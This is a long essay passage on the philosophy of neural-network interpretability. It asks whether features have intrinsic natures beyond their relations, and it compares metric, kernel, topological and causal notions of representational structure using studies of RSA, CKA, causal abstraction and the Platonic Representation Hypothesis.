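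Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, looked for a performance benefit by training 180 image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. The classifiers that matched were more accurate at every layer tested, and the gap was larger for deeper layers. This fits the hypothesis that some axes work better than others with a given nonlinear function. But soft matching also responds to the geometry of the whole layer, so a network that matches the reference may benefit from copying its geometry as well as its axes. The networks rewarded for avoiding the reference axes also had to avoid a solution known to work, which could have lowered their accuracy even if no axes are better than others.

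### When a task forces the axes to agree

Yamins and Nayebi give a mathematical explanation for shared axes. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant shift, takes the values entering the hidden units of one network to those of the other. The networks are strongly aligned if the units also match one to one, apart from differences of scale. A rotation can produce weak alignment without strong alignment. They prove that weak alignment at two adjacent layers rules this out if the task uses all the units in the earlier layer.

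For a ReLU unit to be used, the task's inputs must take it both above and below zero, and the next layer must give it some weight. Its contribution to the next layer then has a kink, a sudden change of slope, where the value entering it crosses zero. An affine map that loses no information can't remove a kink or create a new one. If such a map takes one network's next layer to the other's, the two networks must have their kinks in the same places. Two units that cross zero in the same places have proportional inputs, so every used unit has a partner in the other network. (The proof requires different units to have different kinks, so duplicates don't count separately.)

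The theorem also applies when a network uses only some of its units. If a task is so hard that no network of a given design could solve it using fewer than 600 of the 1,000 units in a layer, at least 60% of the units must have partners. Harder tasks therefore force more agreement. The theory gets its name from this idea that greater demands on a network leave fewer different solutions.

Further results, the "zippering" theorems, require weak alignment only at the last layer compared. If the units in every earlier layer are also minimal, which means roughly that none is redundant, strong alignment spreads backwards through the network, except for weights that occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. Two networks with exactly the same outputs are already aligned at the output, so on these assumptions the outputs determine the axes of the hidden neurons, up to order and scale. This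 is much more than outputs determine at the last layer of a softmax network, where they fix only linear relations, and a defender of the epistemic view could call far less unknowable.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to real networks. Yamins and Nayebi argue that trained networks probably use a good share of their units, because larger language models keep improving, but they do not measure how many. They also note that training does not choose weights at random, so it could in principle favour the exceptional cases. When the last layers agree only approximately, the guarantee weakens with each earlier layer. If each layer could double an error, ten layers could multiply the squared error, on which the guarantee depends, by about a million. The theory does not yet include estimates of these constants for real architectures.

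Yamins and Nayebi draw their evidence from earlier experiments, including one in which Imran Thobani and colleagues compared image classifiers trained from different random weights. The networks were close to linearly aligned just before each layer's nonlinear function, much less aligned just after it, and close to aligned again before the next one. Yamins and Nayebi take this pattern as a sign that the nonlinear functions matter to the networks' computation. But if the two networks' units matched one to one with the same signs, applying a ReLU to both would leave them matched. The drop in alignment therefore suggests that many units in these networks did not have exact partners.

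For transformers, the theory predicts shared axes in the hidden units of MLP blocks but only weak alignment in the residual stream. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) looked for shared axes in the residual stream. They gave 627 sentences to 12 language models. For each coordinate in one model, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate in another and checked the correlation on held-out sentences.

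The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the correlation was higher with the models' own axes for every pair of models. These axes also predicted human brain responses slightly better than random ones did, and were usually better at predicting linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical. But a rotation chosen to maximise the agreement did better still in every comparison, and much better for linguistic properties. Most of the information about these properties therefore does not lie along single coordinates, so cataloguing the residual stream one coordinate at a time would miss much of it.

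The preference for the models' own axes was close to zero before training and grew as training went on, so the architecture alone can't explain it. de Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may be responsible. Because Adam scales each weight's update separately, a coordinate of the residual stream may come to receive most of its input from a few MLP neurons and respond to text much as they do. They have not tested this. The result is compatible with Yamins and Nayebi's theorems, which neither guarantee nor rule out shared axes in the residual stream.

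Privileged axes are a problem for the view that the distances within a layer are its whole structure, since a rotation preserves every distance but not the axes. They are less of a problem for structural realism in general. In Yamins and Nayebi's proof, the relations between one layer and the next determine the axes, so a structural realist can accept that the axes are real and hold that a neuron's identity comes from its place in those relations.

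## Whether a feature has an intrinsic nature beyond its relations

If a neuron's place in a network's relations makes it the neuron it is, the same might be true of a feature. The epistemic and ontic theses would then differ little. They differ only if features might have an intrinsic nature, meaning what a feature is like apart from its relations to other things. According to the epistemic thesis, we cannot know this nature, while according to the ontic thesis, it does not exist.

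Several philosophers believe that physical things have intrinsic natures but that science can't discover them. Frank Jackson, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that "we know next to nothing about the intrinsic nature of the world". Physics describes what mass and charge do, but everything they do involves other things. David Lewis used Ramsey sentences to reach a similar view, which he called Ramseyan humility. Any property that played the role of mass would make a Ramsey sentence about mass true, so we can know the role without knowing which property plays it.

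For a feature, four things might be the nature that relations leave out. In the invented layer with Paris, Rome and banana, they would be these:

| Candidate | For the "city" feature |
| --- | --- |
| Coordinates | The numbers 0.6 and 0.8, which locate its direction relative to the two neuron axes |
| Physical realisation | The electrical states that store those numbers in a chip |
| Causal role | Raising the logit for "city" |
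| Content | Being about cities |

A candidate for a feature's intrinsic nature supports epistemic structural realism only if it is intrinsic and unknown. It should also matter to interpretation, because otherwise researchers lose nothing by not knowing it.

### Coordinates and hardware

Each coordinate of a vector is a relation between the vector's direction and a neuron, although coordinates look intrinsic because together they describe the vector completely. In the vector (0.6, 0.8), 0.6 is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the axis of neuron 1, and 0.8 is the corresponding cosine for neuron 2. A table of distances leaves out the coordinates, but these are only further relations. Coordinates are also not hidden, since anyone with the model can print them. They matter in the hidden part of an MLP block, where the neuron axes are privileged, but much less in the residual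 stream.

The hardware is a better candidate for something intrinsic. Of two common 16-bit formats, half precision stores the number 0.6 as 0011100011001101, and bfloat16 stores it as 0011111100011010. In the chip, each digit is a physical state of a memory cell, and that state doesn't depend on what the rest of the network is doing. But an engineer with the right equipment could measure it, so it isn't unknown. It also makes very little difference to interpretation. Neither format can store 0.6 exactly. The nearest value is about 0.6001 in half precision and 0.6016 in bfloat16, so changing formats may slightly change a network's outputs. A researcher who knows those values can predict the change without knowing anything about the memory cells.

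Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea that shows why such properties matter little. Suppose the neurons in a brain differ slightly in colour, and their relative hues happen to mirror some relation among things in the environment. It is implausible that the hues represent that relation, partly because no brain process responds to them.

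Someone who agrees with Jackson or Lewis could reply that we know what electric charge does in a chip but not what charge is in itself. This may be true, but it is equally true of any electrical device, and it is ignorance about matter rather than about features. If we moved the network to a computer that used light instead of electricity, the unknown nature would be that of light rather than charge, but every feature would stay the same.

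### Causal role

Chakravartty argues that the properties science discovers are causal ones. A body's mass, for example, gives it the capacity to accelerate when a force acts on it. The body has this capacity even when nothing is pushing it, so mass belongs to the body's own nature. But knowing about the capacity means knowing which relations the body can enter into. Chakravartty concludes that knowledge of structure includes some knowledge of natures, and that the epistemic view is wrong to separate them.

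A feature's causal role is less intrinsic than this. In the original version of the invented layer, adding (0.6, 0.8) to the activations raises the logit for "city" by 1, because the output vector for "city" is also (0.6, 0.8). If we changed the output vector to (0.8, −0.6), adding the same direction would not change the logit, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The capacity to raise the logit therefore depends on the output weights as well as the direction. Researchers can measure this capacity by intervening, and it matters a great deal to interpretation, but it is not a hidden nature.

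Chakravartty's point about unused capacities does apply to the network as a whole. The network's weights determine how it would respond to inputs that nobody has tried, just as a body's mass determines how it would respond to a push. A table of distances leaves out this part of the modal structure.

### Is anything left over?

Psillos goes further than Chakravartty and denies any real distinction between nature and structure, writing that "the nature and the structure of a physical entity form a continuum" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He argues that the scientific revolution got rid of mysterious forms and substances, and that mature sciences define properties by the laws in which they appear. When physicists explain what an electron is, they list its properties and relations and give equations for its behaviour. It is hard to see what else they could add. If so, restricting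 belief to structural claims "is in fact no restriction at all", as David Papineau wrote.

Psillos and Papineau take this as an objection to structural realism, because it leaves structural realists with the same beliefs as other realists. French and Ladyman also deny that there is a hidden remainder, but they conclude that we have no reason to believe in natures nobody could know, because such natures play no role in science. Brading (2011) similarly seeks a complete structural account of objects in physics, with no unknown or unknowable features left over.

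If an intrinsic nature explains nothing, that is a reason not to believe in it, but it doesn't prove that it isn't there. Bertrand Russell thought there was a positive reason to believe in intrinsic natures. In 1903 he objected to Richard Dedekind's suggestion that the ordinal numbers (first, second, third and so on) are nothing but positions in a sequence. Russell wrote that "if they are to be anything at all, they must be intrinsically something", and must differ from other things as colours differ from sounds. Jackson makes the related point about physics that if we identified the natures of things with their relations, we would no longer be ignorant of those natures, but it would be a mystery what stands in the relations.

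In a neural network, the relata are activation vectors, which easily meet Russell's demand that relata be "intrinsically something" because each is a definite list of numbers. But this doesn't help us decide which vectors to catalogue as features. The vectors (0.28, 0.96) and (0.6, 0.8) meet the demand equally well, and nothing about them, considered individually, makes one a feature and the other not.

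Lewis's humility is also harder to defend here than in physics. It depends on our knowing a role without being able to find out what plays it. Someone who knows that some direction is the most efficient way to raise the logit for "city" can inspect the model and see that it is (0.6, 0.8). Physicists have no comparable way to find out what plays the role of mass. People who can see only a network's outputs are closer to the situation Lewis describes, but they lack access to the distances as well as the vectors.

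Psillos's claim is more convincing for features than for electrons. It makes sense to wonder whether there is more to an electron than its behaviour, but researchers posit features to explain which inputs a network responds to and what it does as a result. If a feature had all the same relations as "city" to inputs, outputs and other directions, but a different inner nature, nobody studying the network would have any reason to count it as a different feature. This favours the ontic thesis over versions of the epistemic thesis that rely on hidden natures, but not over ordinary realism about features, because a realist who thinks that the network uses one particular set of directions need not believe in hidden natures either.

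### Which corner is A?

Relations can also leave out something that is neither hidden nor intrinsic. Suppose we delete the names from the distance table for the square of inputs A, B, C and D. We can still work out from the table that the points form a square, but not which point is A.

If we try to restore the names, A can go at any of the four corners. C must then go at the opposite corner, but B and D can go either way round. This makes 4 × 2 = 8 ways to restore the names while keeping the original distances. They correspond to the square's eight symmetries, which are four reflections and four rotations, counting the one that leaves the square alone.

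Four names can be put on the four corners of a square in 24 ways. The labelled table shows that C is opposite A, which rules out 16 of them. The remaining 8 differ only in how the square is turned or flipped, which RSA ignores. RSA can detect the other 16 because each row of its table belongs to a known input.

Some arrangements are less symmetrical. The three distances between Paris, Rome and banana are all different, so we could tell the points apart without their names, but we couldn't tell that one of them was Paris. Three villages 1.4, 7.1 and 8 kilometres apart would fit the same pattern equally well, much as in Newman's objection. If we added thousands of inputs, the pattern might become distinctive enough to match the points in one network with those in another, but it still wouldn't connect any of them to Paris.

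Labels therefore distinguish points that the distances cannot, and they connect the points to things outside the layer. Further relations among the points can sometimes distinguish them without labels, but can never connect them to anything outside the layer.

A view that relies on labels is not purely structural by Russell's strict standard, because a label picks out a particular input and not just a logical form. But as Chakravartty explains, John Worrall and Elie Zahar apply that standard only to unobservable things, so a theory's observation terms keep their ordinary meanings. Labels are like observation terms, so an epistemic structural realist like Worrall can use them freely.

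An ontic structural realist can treat a label as one more relation. The label "Paris" then marks the activation vector that the text "Paris" causes, and the structure includes inputs as well as activations. But this requires a way to say which input is which. A language model gives each piece of text a number, and we could identify "Paris" by its place in the list of numbers, but we would then have to identify the list. At some point a person has to pick out a piece of text directly, so labelled structure is relational but not purely structural. This is an objection to the view that a representation is nothing but a pattern of distances, though not to the weaker ontic thesis, which denies the existence of individual features but not of inputs.

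### From labels to content

A label identifies the input that produced an activation, but not what the activation represents. The row for "Paris" comes from a piece of text, and it might represent the city, the word, or the other words that tend to appear nearby. Of the four candidates, content matters most to interpretation, because a researcher who names a feature "city" is trying to describe its content.

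Philosophers who hope to derive content from structure often start with maps. A map represents a region partly because the distances between its dots match the distances between towns. Philosophers call this structural representation, and they disagree about whether activation spaces represent things this way.

Majid Beni's cognitive structural realism is an account of how scientific theories represent the world. His blog post *Introducing Cognitive Structures* proposes replacing the abstract structures of other structural realists with structures embodied in cognitive mechanisms, such as the activation spaces of neural networks. He argues that these spaces connect theories to reality because they tend to reflect the causal structure of the world. Beni builds on Churchland, who sees scientific progress partly as better maps absorbing worse ones.

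In *El realismo estructural cognitivo en filosofía de la ciencia*, Vázquez del Mercado (2023) finds only two defenders of cognitive structural realism, Churchland and Beni. Both hold what Vázquez del Mercado calls the strong version, on which the structure of a theory is physically present in the cognition of the scientist who uses it. Part of the motivation is that a mathematical correspondence holds between a theory and many different things, so it can't determine which of them the theory is about.

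Physical embodiment alone does not solve this problem. Williams imagines that the distances among activations in a frog's brain happen to match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's activations are physical, but they are not about asteroids. If Beni's theory avoids this result, it is because it also requires a causal connection to the world, which the activation space does not contain.

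In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Marco Facchin argues that activation spaces are not structural representations. Facchin relies on a widely used account modelled on maps, in which a structural representation is a single object whose parts correspond to the parts of what it represents. A region of the brain can't produce two different patterns of activity at the same time, so the responses that make up its activation space never exist together as parts of one object. The table of distances used in RSA isn't in the brain either, since researchers compute it. Facchin adds that similar responses don't always indicate similar representations. For example, a person's responses to a smiling face and a puppy might be alike only because the person judges both to be good.

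The argument about timing is weaker for language models. A model stores an output vector for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary and uses all of these vectors together each time it computes the probabilities of what comes next. The vectors exist at the same time, so they could be parts of a single map. This doesn't show that they are, because on the account Facchin uses, the resemblance must also guide what the system does, and be able to do so even when the thing represented isn't currently affecting it.

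Facchin accepts a weaker possibility, which may be enough for a structural realist about features. An individual activation could get its content from its place in a set of activations whose relations mirror those in some part of the world. Facchin calls these activations "carriers of structural contents". Their physical form can be almost arbitrary, as long as they stand in the right relations to each other, which is another reason not to look for a feature's nature in the hardware. But Facchin leaves the full theory of content to others, and denies that this kind of content could play the causal role that some neuroscientists and philosophers want it to.

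### Whether the network uses the structure

Most defenders of structural representation agree that a resemblance counts as representation only if the system uses it. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, shows that this requirement is ambiguous. Some crickets have hearing cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose that one of these cells is either on or off. Its firing rate is higher when it is on, and the frequency of the sound is higher when a bat is calling, so the two pairs correspond. The cricket benefits from this correspondence because the cell is on when a bat is calling. But the cricket uses each state separately, not the relation between them. Someone who plans a trip from Paris to Berlin with a map, by contrast, has to use the relation between two dots.

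If a system only has to use the individual states, even the cricket's cell is a structural representation. Artiga also considers a stricter definition that requires the system to use the relations between states, which excludes the cell. In a neural network, if a later layer uses only how far an activation extends along the "city" direction, the direction works much like the cricket's cell, and an entry in a list of features describes it well. But if a later layer depends on the difference between two activations, such a list leaves out a relation the network uses.

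Williams applies the requirement to language models by asking whether a model's processing is sensitive to the relations among its activations, and whether the model succeeds at its tasks because those relations match relations in the world.

There is some evidence that models are sensitive to relations between activations. Jack Merullo and colleagues found a vector that helps language models get from a country to its capital. Adding it to the activations for "China" made a model answer "Beijing", and adding it to those for "Somalia" produced "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams speculates that a model might find such a vector by comparing the activations for "France" and "Paris", then apply it to "Poland". Merullo and colleagues showed that adding the vector can change a model's answer, but not that the model compares two activations.

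It is harder to show that a match with the world explains a model's success. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared three language models' activations for colour words with a standard map of how similar the colours look, and found a modest but statistically significant match. However, people use words for similar colours in similar ways, so a model that had learned only these patterns of use might show the same match as a side effect.

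Interventions could help separate these explanations. Yida Chen and colleagues used a linear probe to estimate where a model's activations placed various cities, then moved the activations. Moving them away from a city's true location made the model much worse at naming the city's country, while moving them closer helped only a little. Williams points out that this study did not test a rival structure based on patterns in text. A better experiment would adjust a layer's activations to fit either the true relations between countries and capitals or the pairs of names that most often appear together, such as Australia and Sydney. Researchers could then see which change improved the model's performance more.

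What counts as better performance depends on the model's training. Suppose that Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but most people hadn't heard and kept writing that it was Warsaw. "Warsaw" would still be the successful answer for a model trained only to predict text, but a mistake for one also trained to answer truthfully. Williams concludes that a model's training history helps to determine which correspondences can explain its success, and so what it represents.

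If this is right, two models with identical weights but different histories could differ in what they represent. Content would not be intrinsic to a feature, or even to a whole network. We often do not know what a feature's content is, but experiments and training records can help us find out, whereas they could not reveal the intrinsic natures that Jackson and Lewis had in mind.

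## Which relations count as the structure: distances, kernels, topology or causes

Structural realists about networks hold either that we can know only the structure or that only the structure exists. Both views have to specify which relations belong to the structure, because the activations in a layer stand in many relations at once. In the invented layer, the activation for Paris is 1.4 from the activation for Rome, is Rome's nearest neighbour, and raises the logit for "city" by about as much as Rome's does. Some changes to a network alter one of these relations without altering the others.

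Researchers have four main candidates for the structure. Metric structure consists of the distances between points, which RSA compares. Shape distances, such as the Procrustes distance, measure the gap that remains after one set of points is rotated to fit another as closely as possible. Kernel structure consists of similarities, which CKA compares. Topological structure consists of which inputs are neighbours and whether the points form clusters, loops or holes. Causal structure consists of what would happen if an input or an activation changed.

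### Stretching the square

Suppose a researcher doubles neuron 1's activation for every input in the original four-point layer and halves the next layer's weights on that neuron.

| Input | Original | Stretched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| C | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| D | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

B used to be closest to A and C, at a distance of √2, and farthest from D, at 2. It is still 2 from D but is now √5 (about 2.24) from A and C, so D has become its nearest neighbour. The correlation between the old and new distance tables is 0.53.

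To compute linear CKA, let X hold the original activations and Y the stretched ones. YᵀX has 4 and 2 on its diagonal, so its squared entries add up to 20. XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal and YᵀY has 8 and 2, so their norms are √8 and √68. CKA is 20 divided by the product of these norms, which is 20/√544, or about 0.86.

For centred data, the table of distances and the table of similarities contain the same information. The values 0.53 and 0.86 differ only because the two methods weigh the changes differently. Metric and kernel structure are one candidate unless the kernel is nonlinear. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, for example, treats two inputs as similar only if they lie within roughly a chosen distance of each other, so it can ignore differences among large distances.

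Stretching the layer doesn't change what a linear readout can compute. In the original layer, the weights (1, 1) give A and B a score of 1 and C and D a score of −1. In the stretched layer, the weights (0.5, 1) give the same scores. In general, replacing (w₁, w₂) with (w₁/2, w₂) preserves the scores. The researcher made this change to the next layer, so the network's outputs stay the same.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes a dispute about whether a similarity measure should ignore invertible linear maps of a layer's activations. Maithra Raghu and colleagues argued that it should, because the next linear layer can undo any such map. Simon Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA, replied that training is not invariant to these maps. They also pointed out that if a layer has more neurons than the researcher has inputs, a measure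 that ignores invertible linear maps counts all layers with linearly independent activations as equivalent. Both sides have a point, since Raghu's argument concerns what a network could compute from a layer and Kornblith's concerns what a researcher can learn by comparing layers.

Stretching a layer can also change the topology that a researcher measures. Stretching a circle into an ellipse does not close its hole, but a researcher has only a finite number of points and has to infer the hole from the distances between them. One way to do this is to link any two inputs that are closer than some threshold, such as 80% of the largest distance in the layer. In the original square, this links the four sides but not the diagonals, so the points form a loop. In the stretched layer, it also links B and D, which divides the loop into two triangles. The standard method treats a triangle as filled in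 once all three corners are linked, so it no longer detects a hole. No other threshold restores the hole, because B and D are closer together than any two corners that share a side.

The four candidates compare as follows:

| Structure | What it ignores | What it can detect | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metric | Rotations, reflections, shifts and, in RSA, overall scale | Which inputs noise would confuse | Different features can produce the same distances |
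| Kernel | With a linear kernel, the same changes as RSA | Shared similarities, especially along directions of large variation | Unrelated layers can score highly if neurons outnumber inputs |
| Topological | Also changes of distance that leave neighbours and holes alone | Clusters, loops and shared neighbours | It discards distances that may matter and depends on a threshold |
| Causal | Changes for which the rest of the network compensates | Which differences the network uses | The result depends on how the researcher may map activations to variables |

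### Why someone might prefer neighbours

Lin and Kriegeskorte give two reasons to discard some of the information in distances. Measurement noise makes very small distances unreliable in brain data. Differences among very large distances may not matter to the computation, because once a system can perfectly tell two stimuli apart, moving their representations further apart does not help. They compare a representation to a storage room, where related things need to be together and unrelated things only need to be somewhere else. There is one direction towards a given place but many directions away from it, so large distances could easily vary between brains or networks without any difference in function.

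Topological RSA uses a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u. Distances below l become 0, distances above u become 1, and a distance d between l and u becomes (d − l)/(u − l). If l is 0 and u is the largest distance, this is ordinary RSA up to scale. As l and u get closer, the table of distances approaches a list of which pairs are neighbours.

Lin and Kriegeskorte tested whether such tables could identify a layer of a network from copies trained with different random starting weights, and a region of one person's brain from scans of other people. Topological RSA did about as well as ordinary RSA, so much of the detail in the distances is unnecessary for recognising a layer or region. But a table of neighbours may work like a fingerprint, identifying a layer or region without explaining anything it does.

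### The same distances from different features

Two systems can also have the same distances for unrelated reasons. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical case in which one system responds only to how shiny objects are and another only to their shape. Balloons and light bulbs are both shiny and round, while dogs are neither. On pictures of such objects, the two systems' distance tables would agree closely, although neither system detects what the other does.

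To show that this can happen in trained networks, they took a standard image classifier and measured the distances between its responses to the ten categories of CIFAR-10. They then added a single pixel to every training image, positioned by category so that categories far apart in the first network had pixels far apart in the image. A second network trained on these images relied entirely on the pixel, classifying images perfectly when it was there and at about chance when it was not. When both networks saw images with the pixel, their RSA score was nearly as high as the score between two normally trained networks.

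Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. A network that relied on a small patch added to each picture matched the monkeys' distances as well as a network that had learned to recognise the objects themselves.

Dujmović and colleagues chose the positions of these pixels and patches to produce agreement, so the experiments do not measure how often it happens by accident. They argue that it is likely in ordinary datasets, because categories tend to fall into hierarchies. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship, so networks that use different features could still produce similar distances.

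A different set of images can reveal the difference. The scores were low when the images lacked the pixel or when the pixels' positions did not follow the first network's distances. When the positions did follow them, the two networks really had similar distances, so the RSA scores were correct, but it would be wrong to infer that the networks had picked up on the same thing. This is a problem for anyone who identifies a representation with its distances on one set of inputs, but less so for someone who includes the distances on every possible input.

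### The same function with different distances

Networks that compute the same function can also have different distances between their hidden activations, just as distances can differ at a softmax output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves this for two-layer linear networks. Such a network maps an input x to hidden activations W₁x and then to the output W₂W₁x. W₂ can compensate for any invertible linear change to the hidden activations, such as stretching the square. The paper also derives a formula for every pair of weight matrices that minimizes training error. In some of these solutions, the hidden layer carries information that the task doesn't need, and the second layer cancels it out. The table of similarities between hidden activations can then be almost anything. In one example, the network places a set of items correctly in a hierarchy while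 their hidden activations form the outline of an elephant.

The reverse is possible too, because changing only W₂ changes the function and leaves the hidden activations alone.

Trained networks often have similar distances, which is puzzling if function constrains distances so little. Braun and colleagues considered three pressures that might explain the similarity. Two of them, accuracy on new data and robustness to input noise, do not restrict the distances much, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁ and not on how it is divided between the layers.

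Noise in the weights is different, because it affects each layer separately. Errors in the second layer's weights do more harm when the hidden activations are large, and errors in the first layer's weights do more harm when the second layer's weights are large. If H holds the hidden activations and the two kinds of noise have suitable sizes, the extra error is proportional to

‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

apart from a constant. Suppose the outputs of the four-point network simply reproduce the original coordinates. For the original square, the sum is 4 + 2 = 6. For the stretched version it is 10 + 1.25 = 11.25. The lowest possible value is about 5.66, for a slightly smaller square with its corners 0.84 from the centre. Turning this square makes no difference, but stretching it always raises the sum. Robustness to noise in the weights therefore determines all the distances in this example.

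Someone who knows only a network's outputs might thus be able to infer its distances, given good reason to think that the network is robust in this way. Such robustness is plausible in brains, whose synapses are noisy. An artificial network's weights normally stay fixed after training, but training often favours small weights, which has a similar though not identical effect. Solutions with the smallest weights also have a unique similarity table, but it usually differs from the table of the solutions that best resist noise in the weights. RSA can therefore find a difference between two networks with the same function even if both are in some sense efficient.

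The proof covers only linear networks, but Braun and colleagues also experimented with ReLU networks that classified handwritten digits. In one, they rearranged the hidden activations of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. They also enlarged such networks while preserving their function exactly, for example by adding neurons that have no effect on the output. Noise in the weights usually harmed the enlarged networks more than the originals, as the linear theory would suggest.

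### Causal structure and the maps it needs

Causal structure seems better suited to explaining function, since it concerns what would happen if something inside the network changed. The most developed account of it is causal abstraction, which specifies when a network implements a simpler algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm first works out whether each pair matches, then checks whether the two answers agree.

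To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers choose a part of the hidden layer that might hold the answer for the first pair. They run the network on one input and replace the activations in that part with those from another input. Suppose the first pair matches in the original input but not in the other, and the second pair in the original input does not match. The swap should then change the output from "no" to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's.

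In earlier work, Geiger and other colleagues couldn't find groups of neurons in a trained network that passed this test, but succeeded after rotating the axes of a hidden layer. The result of a test of causal structure therefore depends on which changes of axes a researcher allows. Geiger and colleagues build this into their definition, under which a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps.

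One of their examples shows how much can depend on this class. A network has two hidden units, in which 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no". Unit 1 records whether the first pair matches. Unit 2 computes the final answer in one step, and the output copies it. Nothing uses unit 1, so this network does not seem to follow the two-step algorithm. But a researcher can define a new variable that is 1 when the two units agree and 0 when they differ. This variable always encodes whether the second pair matches.

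Now suppose the first pair matches and the second does not, so the units are at (1, 0) and the output is "no". The researcher changes the answer for the first pair to 0 and holds the new variable at 0. Unit 1 is now 0 and the units must still differ, so unit 2 becomes 1 and the output changes to "yes". The algorithm predicts this change, and every other swap also works. But this swap succeeds only because converting the variables back into activations writes the correct answer directly into unit 2.

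A linear map cannot do this. With a linear map, unit 2's activation after a swap is the sum of two numbers, one from the input that supplies the first answer and one from the input that supplies the second. Call the first number p if the first pair matches and p′ if it does not, and call the second q or q′ in the same way. The output should be "yes" when the sum is p + q or p′ + q′, and "no" when it is p + q′ or p′ + q. But the two "yes" sums have the same total as the two "no" sums, so no threshold can separate the "yes" cases from the "no" cases.

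Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. If the maps can be as complicated as we like, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for that task, given four further assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
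- The layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

A sufficiently powerful map can recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm itself and set the activations to values that lead to the desired output, regardless of how the network solves the task.

The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, not that anyone could find it or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained different kinds of maps and tested them on new examples. In one task, a language model has to complete a text with the right name. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to", the answer is "Juana". With nonlinear maps, the swaps were 100% accurate for models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close only for a fully trained model. On the matching task, nonlinear maps reached more than 80%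 accuracy with an untrained network, though they stayed at about 50% for one of the three algorithms tested.

These results show that a successful swap proves little unless the map is simple. Allowing only linear maps solves the problem but assumes that networks encode their variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no nonlinearly encoded variable with a causal role in a pretrained language model, but they cite a small recurrent network that has one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that more than one map can work even for one network and one algorithm.

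### What independently trained models share

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a good test for these candidates because it is the claim that networks are coming to share a structure. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models improve, even vision and language models converge on "a shared statistical model of reality". They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the accompanying text to language models. For each item, they found the ten nearest neighbours in both models and computed the proportion the two lists shared, a measure called mutual k-nearest neighbours. They also reported convergence with other measures, such as CKA.

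Their theory is about kernels. Let P(a, b) be the probability that two events occur together, and P(a) and P(b) their separate probabilities. The pointwise mutual information,

log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Some methods train a model to distinguish pairs that occur together from random pairs. With unlimited data and capacity, the dot product of two activation vectors then approaches this quantity. If every picture and every text also corresponded to exactly one event, the quantity would be the same for both. All ideal models would therefore have the same kernel, and their activations would differ only by a rotation. The theory thus predicts that models will come to share distances as well as neighbours.

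Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that only the neighbours passed a stricter test. They noticed that larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to agreement. One reason is that they have more neurons. For two layers of independent random noise with d neurons each, linear CKA over n inputs is roughly d/(n + d). In this experiment some layers had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs, so pure noise would score about 0.89. The effect is smaller on real activations, which vary mostly along fewer directions. Deeper models also have an advantage, because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best score.

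Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling which text went with which picture and finding the best score each time. They then counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. This correction matters for neighbours too. In the stretched square, each corner's two nearest neighbours overlap with the original ones by 75% on average, but picking two of the other three corners at random would give 67%. With ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, however, chance overlap is only 1%.

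Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but when neighbours were compared it stayed near 0.85. CKA with an RBF kernel narrow enough to compare only short distances showed no agreement after the correction. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those inputs are.

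*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour lists are local and ignore distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. For all 204 pairs of models, the proportion of links shared by the two trees was significantly above chance, and it generally rose with model size. The paper concludes that global relations converge too.

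This conclusion is weaker than it looks because the minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. At least 512 of the 1,023 links in each tree are therefore nearest-neighbour links, so the rank correlation of 0.968 between tree scores and neighbour scores is unsurprising. The trees may contain little information about the large-scale arrangement of the inputs.

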